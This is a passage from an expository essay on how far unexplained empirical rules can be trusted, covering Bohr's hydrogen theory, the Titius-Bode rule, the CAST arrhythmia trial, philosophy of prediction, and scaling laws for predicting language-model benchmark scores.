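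frequency = (2π²mₑe⁴/h³) × (1/τ₂² − 1/τ₁²).

This is the hydrogen formula, where τ₂ is 2 for Balmer's series and 3 for Paschen's. The factor in front is Rydberg's N0 multiplied by the speed of light, and Bohr could calculate it from measurements of e, mₑ and h. He got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, compared with 3.290 × 10¹⁵ from spectra.

The two values differ by about 6%. Bohr considered this within the uncertainty of the measurements, reasonably, since the calculation uses the cube of h and a 1% error in h shifts the result by 3%. But a 6% error would put hydrogen's red line about 400 ångströms from where it is, so a spectroscopist who wanted a wavelength would have gone on using the fitted number. Bohr had shown that N0 need not be a free parameter, because it followed from three quantities that physicists had measured in experiments unrelated to spectral series. The same calculation gave two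 figures that nobody could get from Rydberg's formula, a diameter of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres for the hydrogen atom and about 13 volts to ionise it, both of the right order of magnitude.

Bohr acknowledged that he had built part of this result into his theory. He took the form of the law from the hydrogen spectrum and chose his condition on the orbits so that it would lead to Balmer's formula. He then fixed the remaining number by requiring that, for very large orbits, the frequency of the light should match the frequency at which the electron goes round, as in ordinary electrodynamics. The squares in the formula are therefore weak evidence for his theory, because he designed it to produce them, while the value of the constant is much stronger evidence.

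Bohr's assumptions were also unexplained. Rutherford objected that an electron would have to know beforehand where it was going to stop, since the frequency of its light depends on the state it ends in. The physicist James Jeans told a meeting in September 1913 that the only justification for them so far was "the very weighty one of success". Both remarks are in the historian Helge Kragh's survey, *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)* (2010). In a sense, Bohr had explained one rule with others that were themselves unexplained. But his rules involved the charge and mass of real parts of the atom, so physicists could ask what would happen if those parts were different.

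### A nucleus with twice the charge

Suppose the nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's and a single electron circles it. This is a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons. The energies in step 4 depend on the square of the nuclear charge, so they are all four times as large, and the formula becomes

frequency = 4 × (2π²mₑe⁴/h³) × (1/τ₂² − 1/τ₁²).

Because 4/τ² equals 1/(τ/2)², setting τ₂ = 4 turns the formula into Balmer's, with τ₁/2 in place of his whole number. Odd values of τ₁ make τ₁/2 a half-integer and give the lines of Zeta Puppis, while even values give lines that coincide with hydrogen's. The half-integers had worked because the helium nucleus has two units of charge.

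With τ₂ = 3, Bohr's formula gives the line at 4686 ångströms when τ₁ is 4 and the line at 3203 ångströms when τ₁ is 5. Fowler had assigned these lines to two separate series, one of which did not fit Rydberg's scheme, but in Bohr's account they are adjacent lines in a single series.

Bohr could also explain why ordinary helium tubes did not show the lines. A helium atom must first lose both electrons and then catch one, and removing the second takes much more energy than removing the first. A very hot star or a violent discharge might supply enough energy. Bohr suggested that the hydrogen atoms in Fowler's tubes, which can take on an extra electron, were helping to remove electrons from the helium. In the earlier account, hydrogen had produced the lines and helium had played the helping role.

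The obvious test was to look for the lines in helium alone. Evan Evans, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester, reported in September 1913 that his experiments supported Bohr. He had seen the lines in tubes from which he had apparently removed all the hydrogen. The German physicist Johannes Stark also saw the 4686 line in a helium tube that showed no trace of hydrogen's lines. Merton doubted that this settled the question, because experimenters found it extremely difficult to remove all the hydrogen, and a little might remain without showing its own lines.

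Merton tried to find the mass of the emitting atoms instead. In a thin gas, the random motion of the atoms blurs each line, and lighter atoms move faster and blur it more. Other physicists had confirmed the formula for this effect by experiment, but Merton applied it to a new kind of line, the 4686 line, and got about one-tenth of the mass of a hydrogen atom. That fits neither gas nor anything else known to emit such a spectrum. He warned that unknown circumstances might control the width of lines of this kind, and they evidently did.

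### The ratio that was not quite four

Fowler had a better objection than the possible trace of hydrogen. If Bohr was right, the constant for the helium lines should be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen, but Fowler's measurements gave a ratio of about 4.0016. For the 4686 line, that is a difference of about 2 ångströms, far too much for a spectroscopist to overlook.

Bohr replied in October 1913 that he had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. A real nucleus moves a little as the electron goes round, because the two circle their common centre of mass. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass mₑ by mₑM/(mₑ + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Hydrogen's nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron and helium's about four times heavier still, so hydrogen's constant shrinks by more. The ratio becomes

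4 × (1 + mₑ/M for hydrogen) / (1 + mₑ/M for helium) = 4.00163.

Fowler accepted that this agreed with his data. Older data could not have decided the matter. McEachern and Friedrich (2024), in *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model*, calculate that Pickering's 1897 wavelengths would have given 4.00101 or 4.00011, depending on which of his two sets of measurements is used.

Pickering and Bohr each changed a formula after it failed to match the lines, but only Pickering chose a number, −1032, to make it fit. Bohr's correction accounted for the motion of the nucleus, which should have been in the calculation from the start, and used masses that physicists had already estimated. It also affected the predictions for lines that were not in dispute, and experimenters could check those.

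With the corrected constant, the helium lines that were supposed to coincide with hydrogen's no longer do so exactly. One of them should lie about 2.7 ångströms to the short-wavelength side of hydrogen's red line, and the others should be similarly displaced. Evans wrote that if these lines were absent, the theory was wrong. By the end of 1914 he had found them where Bohr's theory predicted.

Rydberg's "common" constant, N0, also turned out to vary between elements. Bohr calculated a value of 109,735 per centimetre for an infinitely heavy nucleus. Hydrogen's value is about 60 lower and helium's about 15 lower, and for heavy elements the difference nearly vanishes. Rydberg had measured N0 from hydrogen, the element whose value is furthest from all the others. The error is only about 1 part in 1,800, too small to matter next to the other errors in his formula for lithium or gallium.

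In 1914, Fowler used the relation in reverse to calculate the ratio of the hydrogen nucleus's mass to the electron's from the spectra. According to Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, he got 1836, with an uncertainty of about 12. The modern value is also 1836 to the nearest whole number.

Atoms of one element can have nuclei of different masses, called isotopes. The most surprising consequence of Bohr's formula, which took longer to confirm, was that the lines of different isotopes should be slightly displaced from one another. *The isotope effect* (Kragh, 2011) traces the history of this prediction. Bohr and a colleague in Copenhagen searched without success for a hydrogen isotope of mass 3, which does not occur naturally in any useful amount. In 1932 Harold Urey, George Murphy and Ferdinand Brickwedde, guided directly by Bohr's theory, found the isotope of mass 2, deuterium,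 by its spectrum. Its red line is about 1.8 ångströms from that of ordinary hydrogen. Rydberg's formula has no quantity representing the mass of the nucleus, so nobody using it alone would have had a reason to look for a faint line beside hydrogen's red one, let alone at that distance.

Fowler did not think Bohr's theory was needed to assign the lines to helium. He had shown by then that certain lines of the alkaline earth metals, which appear in strong discharges, form series with a constant of 4N0 instead of N0. The Zeta Puppis lines could be the same kind of series for helium. This argument from one empirical regularity to another identified the right element, but Fowler made it after Bohr had pointed to helium, and it did not explain the factor of 4. In Bohr's theory, the factor arose because these atoms had lost an electron, so the outermost remaining one was attracted by two units of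 charge.

### Which lines appear

Balmer's formula doesn't predict which of its lines can be seen in a given source. By 1913 observers had counted 33 lines of the series in the spectra of some celestial bodies, but no more than 12 in vacuum tubes. Someone who knew only the formula might have blamed the instruments for the missing lines.

Bohr's explanation was based on the size of the atom. The diameter of an orbit grows as τ², so an atom with τ = 12 is 144 times as wide as an ordinary one, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ centimetres across. That is the average distance between molecules in a gas at a pressure of 7 millimetres of mercury, roughly a hundredth of an atmosphere. For τ = 33 the diameter is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ centimetres, which is the average distance between molecules at 0.02 millimetres of mercury. At higher pressures there is no room for such large atoms. But a gas that thin emits very little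 light unless its volume is enormous, as it is around a star.

Bohr's conclusion that experimenters might never see the high-numbered lines in the light from vacuum tubes was too strong. Within about eight years, Wood reached the twentieth line by using a very long hydrogen tube. Brackett suggested that the conditions in such a tube made jumps between the larger orbits more probable, so seeing the lines would depend on how often the atoms emit as well as on whether they fit. Still, Bohr's general idea held up well. In 1965 radio astronomers detected microwaves from hydrogen atoms in space in states with τ near 100, where the atom is about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and they have since found states up to about 350.

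Bohr's theory also explained why cold hydrogen gas does not absorb light at the wavelengths of Balmer's lines, while glowing hydrogen does. To absorb this light, an atom must already be in the state τ = 2, and in a cold gas the atoms are not in that state (most of them are also joined into molecules). Sodium vapour does absorb its principal series when cold, so Bohr inferred that those lines start from sodium's normal state. Once physicists interpreted each term in the formula as the energy of a state that an atom might or might not be in, they could begin to predict when a line would occur.

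### Where Bohr's model failed

When Albert Einstein heard in 1913 that the helium lines fitted Bohr's theory, he said that it "must then be right". Fowler was more careful. In the note accepting Bohr's correction, he pointed out that the theory had not yet explained the ordinary spectrum of helium, and it never did. That spectrum comes from atoms that still have one electron in place while the other jumps.

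Bohr could partly explain Rydberg's formula for atoms with several electrons. If one electron is far out, the nucleus and the remaining electrons together attract it with about one unit of charge, as in hydrogen. Its energy is then close to hydrogen's, which is why the constant N0 appears in the formula for every element. The approximation gets worse as the electron comes closer, because the other electrons then act on it separately. This explanation gave a reason to expect Rydberg's formula to be inexact for lithium and showed roughly where it would be most accurate, but it did not yield the shifts that Rydberg had fitted for each series.

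Bohr also wanted to explain heavier atoms and molecules, and he took up both in the later parts of his 1913 work. He arranged the electrons of heavier atoms in flat rings, with two in lithium's inner ring and one in its outer. By 1920 physicists had found the rings inadequate. The American chemist Richard Tolman mockingly compared them to "a pan-cake of rotating electrons". Bohr and his assistant Hendrik Kramers tried two crossed orbits for helium, and in 1921 and 1922 Bohr published an elaborate scheme of interlocking ellipses for the whole periodic table. Many physicists abroad assumed that he had detailed, unpublished calculations for it. Kramers later recalled that there were none, and that Bohr had arrived at the scheme by combining spectroscopic and chemical evidence with intuition.

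Bohr therefore knew a mechanism without knowing where it stopped applying. His success with one-electron atoms tempted him and others to extend it to cases it could not handle, much as Pickering had extended his formula to m = 4. He had, however, acknowledged that the foundations were provisional. In a talk of December 1913, printed as *On the Spectrum of Hydrogen* (1914), he told his audience that they stood "almost entirely on virgin ground" and that it was safest to make as few assumptions as possible.

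Quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model in 1925 and 1926. In quantum mechanics the electron has no definite orbit, and its orbital angular momentum in hydrogen's lowest state is zero, whereas Bohr's condition made it h/2π. Bohr's starting point was false even for hydrogen, yet quantum mechanics gives the same energies for the one-electron atom, the same Rydberg constant and the same correction for the mass of the nucleus. Quantum mechanics also explained ordinary helium. The formula for hydrogen needed only small additions. The lines Balmer had treated as single are groups of lines a small fraction of an ångström apart, and Arnold Sommerfeld accounted for this fine structure in 1916 by including relativity.

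Some of Bohr's assumptions lasted, including the stationary states and the rule that the frequency of light is the energy lost divided by h. The circular orbits didn't last, and Bohr began to give them up early. In *On the quantum theory of radiation and the structure of the atom* (1915), he noted that the orbit cannot always be circular, and that neither the Balmer formula nor the value of its constant depends on a circular orbit.

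## Is the Rydberg formula typical of unexplained rules?

The Rydberg formula is famous because it worked, so its success is weak evidence about how often other unexplained rules work. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right by luck. If we hear only about that person, we may think they have a method. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe a similar argument by the philosopher Eric Barnes that we should trust a successful predictor of coin tosses less once we learn how many people were predicting.

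Many people were guessing at patterns in spectra too. Stoney's multiples, Lecoq's rule for atomic weights and Pickering's first formula for Zeta Puppis each fitted some observations well before failing. Historians mention them mainly because they are part of the story of Balmer, Rydberg and Bohr, and there were probably other failed rules that nobody had reason to remember.

How much passing a test should raise our trust in a rule depends on what share of all proposed rules are sound. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate this with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so a person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. Magnus and Callender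 were asking whether successful scientific theories are true, but the same arithmetic applies to formulas. If sound formulas are rare among those people try, most of the formulas that pass a test with a similar error rate will have passed by luck.

A stricter test makes a positive result much more reliable. If only one healthy person in 10,000 tested positive, a positive result would mean a 91% chance of illness. A formula is tested strictly when its prediction is so precise that it would be very unlikely to come true by chance.

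Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone can find out what share of theories are true. There is no neutral way to count past theories, and the ones still accepted are a biased sample because scientists chose them partly for their success. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, discusses a reply by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, who think the argument from success to truth can also use the rate at which theories in the same field have succeeded. A similar argument could work for predictive rules, but only if people record the failures.

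### A rule for the planets

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius added a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun to a book he was translating, and Johann Bode made it widely known from 1772. In astronomical units (AU), where the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵏ,

where k is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury doesn't fit the sequence, so it gets 0.4 and nothing more.

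| Body | Known in 1766? | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | yes | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | yes | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | yes | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | yes | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | no | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | yes | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | yes | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | no | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2% |
| Neptune | no | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |

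In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus close to the next position the rule predicted. Bode then urged astronomers to look for the missing planet between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres there.

These successes were less impressive than they sound. Each of the rule's outer positions is about twice as far out as the one before. If a new planet were equally likely to be anywhere between two neighbouring positions (on a logarithmic scale), it would fall within 2% of one of them about one time in 17. Uranus was therefore about as strict a test of the rule as a medical test that gives 5% of healthy people a positive result. Ceres turned out to be one of many asteroids in a broad belt. Vesta, found six years later, orbits at 2.36 AU.

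The Titius-Bode rule puts Uranus at 19.6 AU from the Sun and Neptune at 38.8 AU, but Neptune is actually at 30.07 AU. This is close to the midpoint of the two predictions, 29.2 AU, so Neptune is almost as far from the nearest predicted position as a planet between them could be.

Bode's rule had nevertheless helped astronomers find Neptune. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier was trying to explain irregularities in the motion of Uranus by the pull of an unknown planet. He first assumed, from Bode's rule, that this planet was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) gives the average distance in his later solution as about 36 AU, and about 37 for John Couch Adams, who worked on the same problem in England. Both figures were much too large, but Le Verrier's calculation led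 observers in Berlin to the planet in a single night. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) explains that both men had to choose orbits that came close to Neptune's real one to account for the motion of Uranus. Using the theory of gravity to fit the orbits to that motion therefore partly corrected for the bad assumption about distance.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether the Titius-Bode rule is more than luck. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1998) reports that one analysis found a likelihood ratio of between 300 and 700 in favour of a real pattern, while others, which made different assumptions about what chance would produce, found a ratio of about 1. Hayes and Tremaine generated random planetary systems, kept only those likely to be stable, and found that these fitted rules of this type about as well as the real Solar System does. So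 the rule may reflect little more than the fact that planets can't stay in orbits too close together. That would explain roughly regular spacing, but it would give no reason to expect a planet at 38.8 AU.

*Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) fits a similar rule to 32 planetary systems, including our own. At least six have an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. These fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because planets numbered in order of distance will fit any rising curve fairly well. The paper therefore compares the real systems with 1,000 random ones. It concludes that the pattern is real, though the pattern still has no accepted explanation.

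Douglas and Magnus argue that the rule's two successes were easy to dismiss as flukes because no theory connected them to anything else. But Balmer's formula had no theory behind it either. It was far more precise than the rule, even for lines he had not seen, and anyone could check it again on another tube of hydrogen, whereas astronomers knew of only one planetary system until the 1990s.

### Treating the warning sign

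After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die, and doctors often gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism for the treatment. A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. An extra beat makes the heart contract before it has filled, so it pumps too little blood. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that kills within minutes. Reducing the number of extra beats should therefore have prevented deaths.

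The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. In 1989 they stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

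| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators also stopped a follow-up trial of a third drug early because it raised mortality, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

CAST did not refute the rule that extra beats predict death, so doctors could still use the beats to identify patients at high risk. The mistake was to infer that removing the beats with a drug would also remove the risk. The real danger might have been damaged heart muscle, with the beats mainly a symptom of it. Or the beats might have been dangerous themselves, but the drugs did other harm that outweighed the benefit of removing them. Both explanations fit the trial's results, and Echt and colleagues wrote that the mechanism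 behind the extra deaths was unknown.

A rule can predict well as long as the connection it describes continues, but using it to change an outcome works only if the connection survives the intervention. Language-model developers have to worry about this because they can train a model towards a benchmark, which may break the usual connection between its score and its other abilities. Physicists studying hydrogen did not have this problem, since they were not trying to change atoms by shifting their spectral lines.

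Nine of 49 patients on lorcainide, a related drug, had already died in a 1980 trial, compared with one on placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the investigators put the difference down to chance and did not publish the results until 1993, after the company had dropped the drug for commercial reasons. Doctors in the 1980s were therefore judging the treatment without knowing about one of its worst failures.

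Philosophers often cite CAST to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman objects that the case wasn't a fair comparison, because the drug companies' financial interests had heavily biased the evidence. CAST does at least show that relying on a partly known mechanism can be dangerous, since the doctors' account of extra beats could have been correct and still have left out other effects of the drugs.

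The trial's own result also became a rule that people applied outside its range. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) argues that guidelines extended the warning, without relevant data, to other drugs of the same class and other kinds of heart disease. Most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had undergone procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

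### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates an observation if someone designed it to fit, and predicts the observation if it fits without having been designed to. Most people find predictions more convincing, but John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill, arguing that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason supports the theory rather than the timing.

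Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position. A theory is overfitted if it follows the errors in the data as well as the pattern. One guard against this is the Akaike Information Criterion, which in the form they use gives a model the score

ln(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of free parameters. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

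Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers after seeing all the data. If we can compare the scores of both theories, it doesn't matter that only Penny made predictions. But if we don't know what the theories are or how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she has not overfitted, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

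Douglas and Magnus reply that the criterion can't replace prediction even when we have the theories, because it relies on assumptions that it can't test. For example, suppose we apply it to Fleming's six lines from Zeta Puppis and assume that the measurement errors follow a bell curve of the same width for every line. Pickering's formula, with its two constants adjusted for the best fit, scores about 8 points higher than Balmer's formula with half-integers, even after the penalty for the constants. The criterion favours the wrong formula because one of Fleming's measurements is bad, which violates the assumption about errors. Without that line, the half-integer formula scores about 5 points higher. A search for the next line that Pickering predicted would have exposed the problem.

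Counting parameters is also less objective than it looks. Douglas and Magnus point out that a complicated polynomial becomes a model with one free parameter if someone fixes all the other numbers beforehand. There is no formal rule for when this is legitimate.

Nobody can have faked data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist, whereas a scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that this can count in favour of a theory that accommodates known data, though prediction may have advantages too. Paschen had such a motive, since he knew exactly where he hoped to find hydrogen's infrared lines, so it mattered that Brackett later extended the same series.

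### Which pattern continues?

Even a formula that fits perfectly can be extended in more than one way. In the best-known illustration, by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined later.

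Balmer had a problem of this kind, because he could not tell from the lines he knew how to extend his formula to hydrogen's other series.

Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" terms, those that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". The obvious objection is that this describes our habits without giving a reason to expect nature to follow them. Preferring entrenched terms could also hold back a new science. Rydberg, for example, made progress by working in wavenumbers when other people's tables listed wavelengths.

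The philosopher Marc Lange uses another of Goodman's ideas, the arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims where evidence for one gives no support to the others. If someone lists the irregular results of 99 coin tosses they have already seen and then guesses the hundredth, the first 99 results give no support to the guess. But if the tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails, we would expect the pattern to continue, whether or not anyone had predicted it. On this view, cases support one another when something connects them, and prediction is only indirect evidence of a connection.

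### Changing the system

James Woodward's work on causal explanation suggests testing whether something connects the cases by changing one thing and seeing whether the rule still holds. If it does, he calls the rule invariant under that intervention. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle by hand won't cause one. Invariance is a matter of degree, since stretching a spring changes its pull as Hooke's law states, but only until the spring is stretched so far that it deforms.

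This standard is hard to meet. Giving patients encainide was not an intervention on extra beats in Woodward's sense, because the drug could affect survival in other ways. Doctors would already need to know a good deal about the mechanism to be sure that a treatment affects survival only through the beats. A rule that holds under one kind of change may also fail under another.

Sometimes nobody can experiment on the case that matters. To justify applying a result from rats to humans, for example, we need to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways, but if we knew enough about humans to be sure of that, we wouldn't need to study rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book.

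Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism where important differences are likely. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. They couldn't ethically give aflatoxins to people to find out which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the three species break the poison down. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a late stage, while rats and humans do not. The poison also caused the same kind of mutation in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in humans.

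Steel's method requires researchers to know which stages to compare and to have something to examine. They could study human cells, but they can't examine the stages of a language model that nobody has built.

Applying a result can also change the system. Steel's example is an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Poor villagers who worked for wages benefited at first. But landowners had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented combine harvesters and hired fewer people. Someone with an accurate account of how the village economy worked before the project could still have predicted its effects wrongly.

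### What should raise or lower confidence

These accounts and the examples suggest some ways to check whether an unexplained rule will carry over to new cases, though none can guarantee that it will. Balmer's formula for hydrogen, in its corrected general form, does well on all of these checks, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

- **Free parameters.** Fewer are better. Balmer had one constant for four lines, while Titius had three constants and an exception for six planets.
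- **Precise errors.** A small error is harder to achieve by luck, and users can recognise a failure only if they know how accurate the measurements are.
- **Success outside the fitted range.** Several successes far from the original data are much better than one or two, as Neptune showed.
- **Independent replication.** Other people should be able to repeat the test on new cases, and they should publish the failures too.
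- **A stable object.** Hydrogen atoms did not change between 1885 and 1913, but the village economy changed within a few years.
- **Nobody acting on the measure itself.** If people try to change the measure, its past record as a predictor may no longer apply, even if that record was excellent.

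## How well does training loss predict benchmark scores?

Balmer's hydrogen formula had one free parameter. The usual method of predicting a language model's benchmark score from small experiments has nine, five in a formula for the model's loss and four in the curve that converts loss into a score. The loss formula has a good record when researchers apply it carefully, but the conversion into scores has a much worse one, and someone has counted its failures.

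### The loss law

The most widely used formula for pretraining loss, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- **L** is the pretraining loss.
- **N** is the number of parameters inside the model.
- **D** is the number of tokens (the pieces into which software cuts text) in the training data.
- **E** is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since no one can always guess the next word.
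- **A** and **α** set how much loss a model suffers from being too small, and how quickly this shrinks as N grows.
- **B** and **β** do the same for having too little text.

Developers choose N and D, and estimate the other five numbers from models they have already trained. If α is 0.3, doubling a model's size reduces the term A/N^α by only 19%, and halving the term takes about ten times as many parameters.

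Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, a total called compute and written C. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and L − E then shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both 0.3, ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above E. The next tenfold increase removes 29% of what is left, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

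Researchers have drawn conflicting advice even from this law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of text. Hoffmann's group found that the two should grow at the same rate, so companies that followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each group counted parameters and tuned its small models.

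Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each model size. With four combinations, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. The law describes the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach, and a small model with carelessly chosen settings may have a much higher loss. Large models are less sensitive to these settings, so the experiments on small models need the most careful tuning.

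### From loss to accuracy

In the two-stage method, developers fit the loss law and the S-shaped curve to results from several small models. They then use the law to predict the large model's loss, and the curve to predict its accuracy from that loss.

Suppose that on an invented benchmark with four answer choices, where guessing scores 25%, the true curve is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(10(L − 2.0))).

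The table gives the accuracy at several predicted losses, and the accuracy if the model's actual loss turns out 0.05 lower.

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if loss is 0.05 lower | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25.5% | 25.8% | 0.3 points |
| 2.3 | 28.6% | 30.7% | 2.1 points |
| 2.0 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 9.2 points |
| 1.7 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 1.4 points |

An error of 0.05 in a loss of 2.0 is only 2.5%, but it moves the predicted score by 9 points because the curve of score against loss is steepest there. Developers also most want a prediction in the steep part, where a model goes from barely managing a task to doing it fairly well.

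The predicted score can also be wrong when the predicted loss is exactly right. Suppose the true curve has a ceiling of 100% and its midpoint at a loss of 2.0, and all the small models have losses of 2.3 or more, so they score between 25% and 29%. In that range, a second curve with a ceiling of 60% and its midpoint at 2.076 stays within 0.2 points of the true one. Chance alone moves a score on a 1,000-question test by more than a point, so the small models' scores can't show which curve is right. But at a loss of 1.7, the true curve gives 96% and the second gives 59%. Similarly, the hydrogen lines Balmer fitted all came from one series, and they couldn't determine the formula for the others.

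Developers nevertheless had some early successes, which *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reviews. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from runs that used as little as a thousandth of the model's compute, though performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale. In 2024 Samir Gadre and colleagues found a simple relation between loss and the average error over many tasks. Meta used the two-stage method for its Llama 3 models, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the surrogate. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues turned the method into a procedure that uses a "ladder" of small models to predict scores on multiple-choice benchmarks.

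### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Gadre's group had published results for 46 tasks, so others could check the rule on each one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues plotted them all and called a task predictable if its scores lay close to y = a·exp(cx) + b, where y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable by this definition.

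Prediction failed on the other 28 tasks in several ways. On some, the better models scored worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores rose and then fell, fell and then rose, scattered too widely to be useful, or showed no trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The 39% is not quite the rule's general success rate. A breakthrough task may follow an S-shaped curve well and still count as a failure here, because nobody could have extrapolated the curve from its flat part. Gadre's original claim was also about an average over tasks, which can be smooth even when the individual tasks are not. The rule may therefore predict whether a model will be broadly better but not whether it will have a particular ability. Still, the tasks were well known and widely used by other researchers, and nobody had picked them for being hard to predict.

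The choice of validation text, the text on which researchers measure loss, mattered a great deal. Researchers can compare the losses of models trained on different text only if they measure them on the same validation text. Lourie's group compared models trained on two large collections, C4 and RedPajama, using two validation texts, C4 itself and a set of code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
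|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | The two collections look equal | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. The reversal probably occurs because RedPajama includes a lot of source code and C4 very little. Models trained on RedPajama would have a low loss on code without being better at conversation, so they would look worse at a given loss. A developer who had used only one validation text would have seen a clean trend and no sign of the problem.

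Small differences in set-up can also affect whether a trend appears. Ten of the tasks were also used in a separate study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie's group measured the loss of 200 of that study's saved models on C4 to plot the two studies together. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean law in Magnusson's. Gadre's version had fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in Gadre's data but not in Magnusson's, only because the losses of Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range. Some of the failures may therefore come from poor experiments rather than the tasks, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods could overcome them.

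### Are sudden jumps real?

Breakthrough tasks are the most worrying for anyone who uses small models to predict what large ones can do. On these tasks, models below a certain size score no better than chance, while larger ones do well. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 2022, calling the abilities "emergent". In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks.

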